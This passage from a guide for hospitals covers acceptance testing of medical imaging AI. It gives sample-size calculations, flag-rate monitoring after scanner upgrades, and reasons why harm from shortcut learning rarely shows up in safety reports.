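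These figures describe public summaries, and the confidential files may contain more. The number of sites also doesn't show how evenly the diseased patients were spread among them, so a buyer still needs the counts from question 2.

### A local acceptance test

Even with a good file, a hospital doesn't know how the model will behave on its own scanners. In a 2023 study, *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, de Vries and colleagues ran a commercial model on stored mammograms from a British screening programme. With the threshold set in advance, the model would have recalled 48.3% of the women for further tests. Adjusting the threshold to the site lowered this to 13.0%, compared with 5.0% in the programme's normal practice.

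A hospital can find such a problem before anyone acts on the scores.

1. List the scanners, departments and views that the model will meet. Fix the threshold and the pass marks in writing.
2. Run the model silently on consecutive patients, so that doctors don't see its output.
3. Ask radiologists who haven't seen the scores to establish the diagnosis, with CT or follow-up where available.
4. Calculate sensitivity and specificity for the whole sample, for each scanner, and for patients imaged in bed and standing.
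5. Take some of the images, add or remove the marks that the hospital's own technologists use, and run them again.

The hospital needs the model's scores for this as well as its yes-or-no flags, so the contract should provide for them.

The size of the sample depends on the pass mark. Suppose the hospital will accept a model only if it can show that the sensitivity is above p₀, and expects the true value to be p₁. For an 80% chance of passing a model that is as good as expected, it needs about

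n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁)))/(p₁ − p₀)]²

diseased patients. With p₀ = 0.80 and p₁ = 0.90, the top line is 0.784 + 0.252 = 1.036. Dividing by 0.10 and squaring gives 108 patients. The model passes if it finds at least 95 of them, because the 95% confidence interval then lies entirely above 80%. The same formula works for specificity, and a similar one for comparing two scanners.

| What the hospital wants to show | Expected result | Patients needed |
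|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity above 80% | 90% | 108 with the disease |
| Specificity above 85% | 90% | 363 without it |
| A difference in false alarms between two scanners | 10% and 15% | 683 without the disease per scanner |

If 5% of patients have the disease, a hospital needs about 2,160 consecutive patients to find 108 cases, which may take a busy department a few weeks. If it wants the same assurance for a mobile unit that takes a quarter of the images, it needs about 8,640 consecutive patients across the hospital. Searching old reports for more diseased patients from that unit is quicker, but the hospital then has to draw healthy patients from the same unit and months, or its test will have a site-only baseline above 0.5.

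Small hospitals can rarely collect this many cases. Several of them could pool cases for a test if they use the same scanners and report the results separately. A single hospital can at least compare false alarms between scanners, which requires only healthy patients.

### After a new scanner or protocol

A model that passed testing can fail when the equipment changes. In the mammography study by de Vries and colleagues, the share of women whom the model would have recalled roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography machines, although the model had not changed. A clinic using the model would have faced this increase whether or not a shortcut caused it.

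The share of images the model flags gives the quickest warning, because the hospital can measure it without waiting for diagnoses. Suppose a model normally flags 12% of patients. Among the next 400 patients after an upgrade, the hospital would expect 48 flags, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.12 × 0.88) = 6.5. A count below 35 or above 61 is a reason to suspend the model and investigate. The hospital should count flags separately for each device, since a jump on one mobile unit may not show in the total.

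The share flagged can also change because the patients have changed, as in a winter with more pneumonia. It can stay the same while the model gets worse, if extra false alarms offset missed cases. If the hospital stores raw detector data, it can process the same X-rays with the old and the new software and compare the scores on these paired images, with no further radiation. For a new scanner, the hospital has to repeat the acceptance test on that machine.

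Changes in practice need the same attention as changes in equipment. If a ward starts to X-ray stable patients in bed, or technologists switch to a new side marker, staff may not think to tell the person responsible for the model. If such a change raises all scores by the same amount, a new threshold can correct for it, but it can't fix a model that now ranks patients wrongly.

### Evidence of harm to patients

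No published investigation appears to have traced a patient's injury to a model's use of a hospital, scanner or acquisition shortcut. The most striking results come from laboratory experiments, such as adding ink to images or swapping side markers. Others, including those on chest drains from Munich, come from stored images of real patients whose treatment did not depend on the model's scores.

Some of the experiments tested products that doctors could buy, such as the approved skin cancer network that reacted to ink. It is unknown whether any clinic removed harmless moles because of this reaction.

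The lack of documented cases is weak evidence of safety, because existing reporting systems are poor at finding them. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley et al., 2024) reviewed 429 safety reports to the FDA about AI devices. It classed 108 as potentially related to the AI and 148 as having too little information to decide. A pneumothorax missed because the model relies on chest drains looks like any other miss unless someone compares it with other missed cases and notices that none of the patients had a drain.

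Hospitals can make patterns in a model's errors easier to find by storing the model's score, the software version, the scanner and the view for every image. When a doctor reports an error, the hospital can then check whether the model has made similar errors on the same device.
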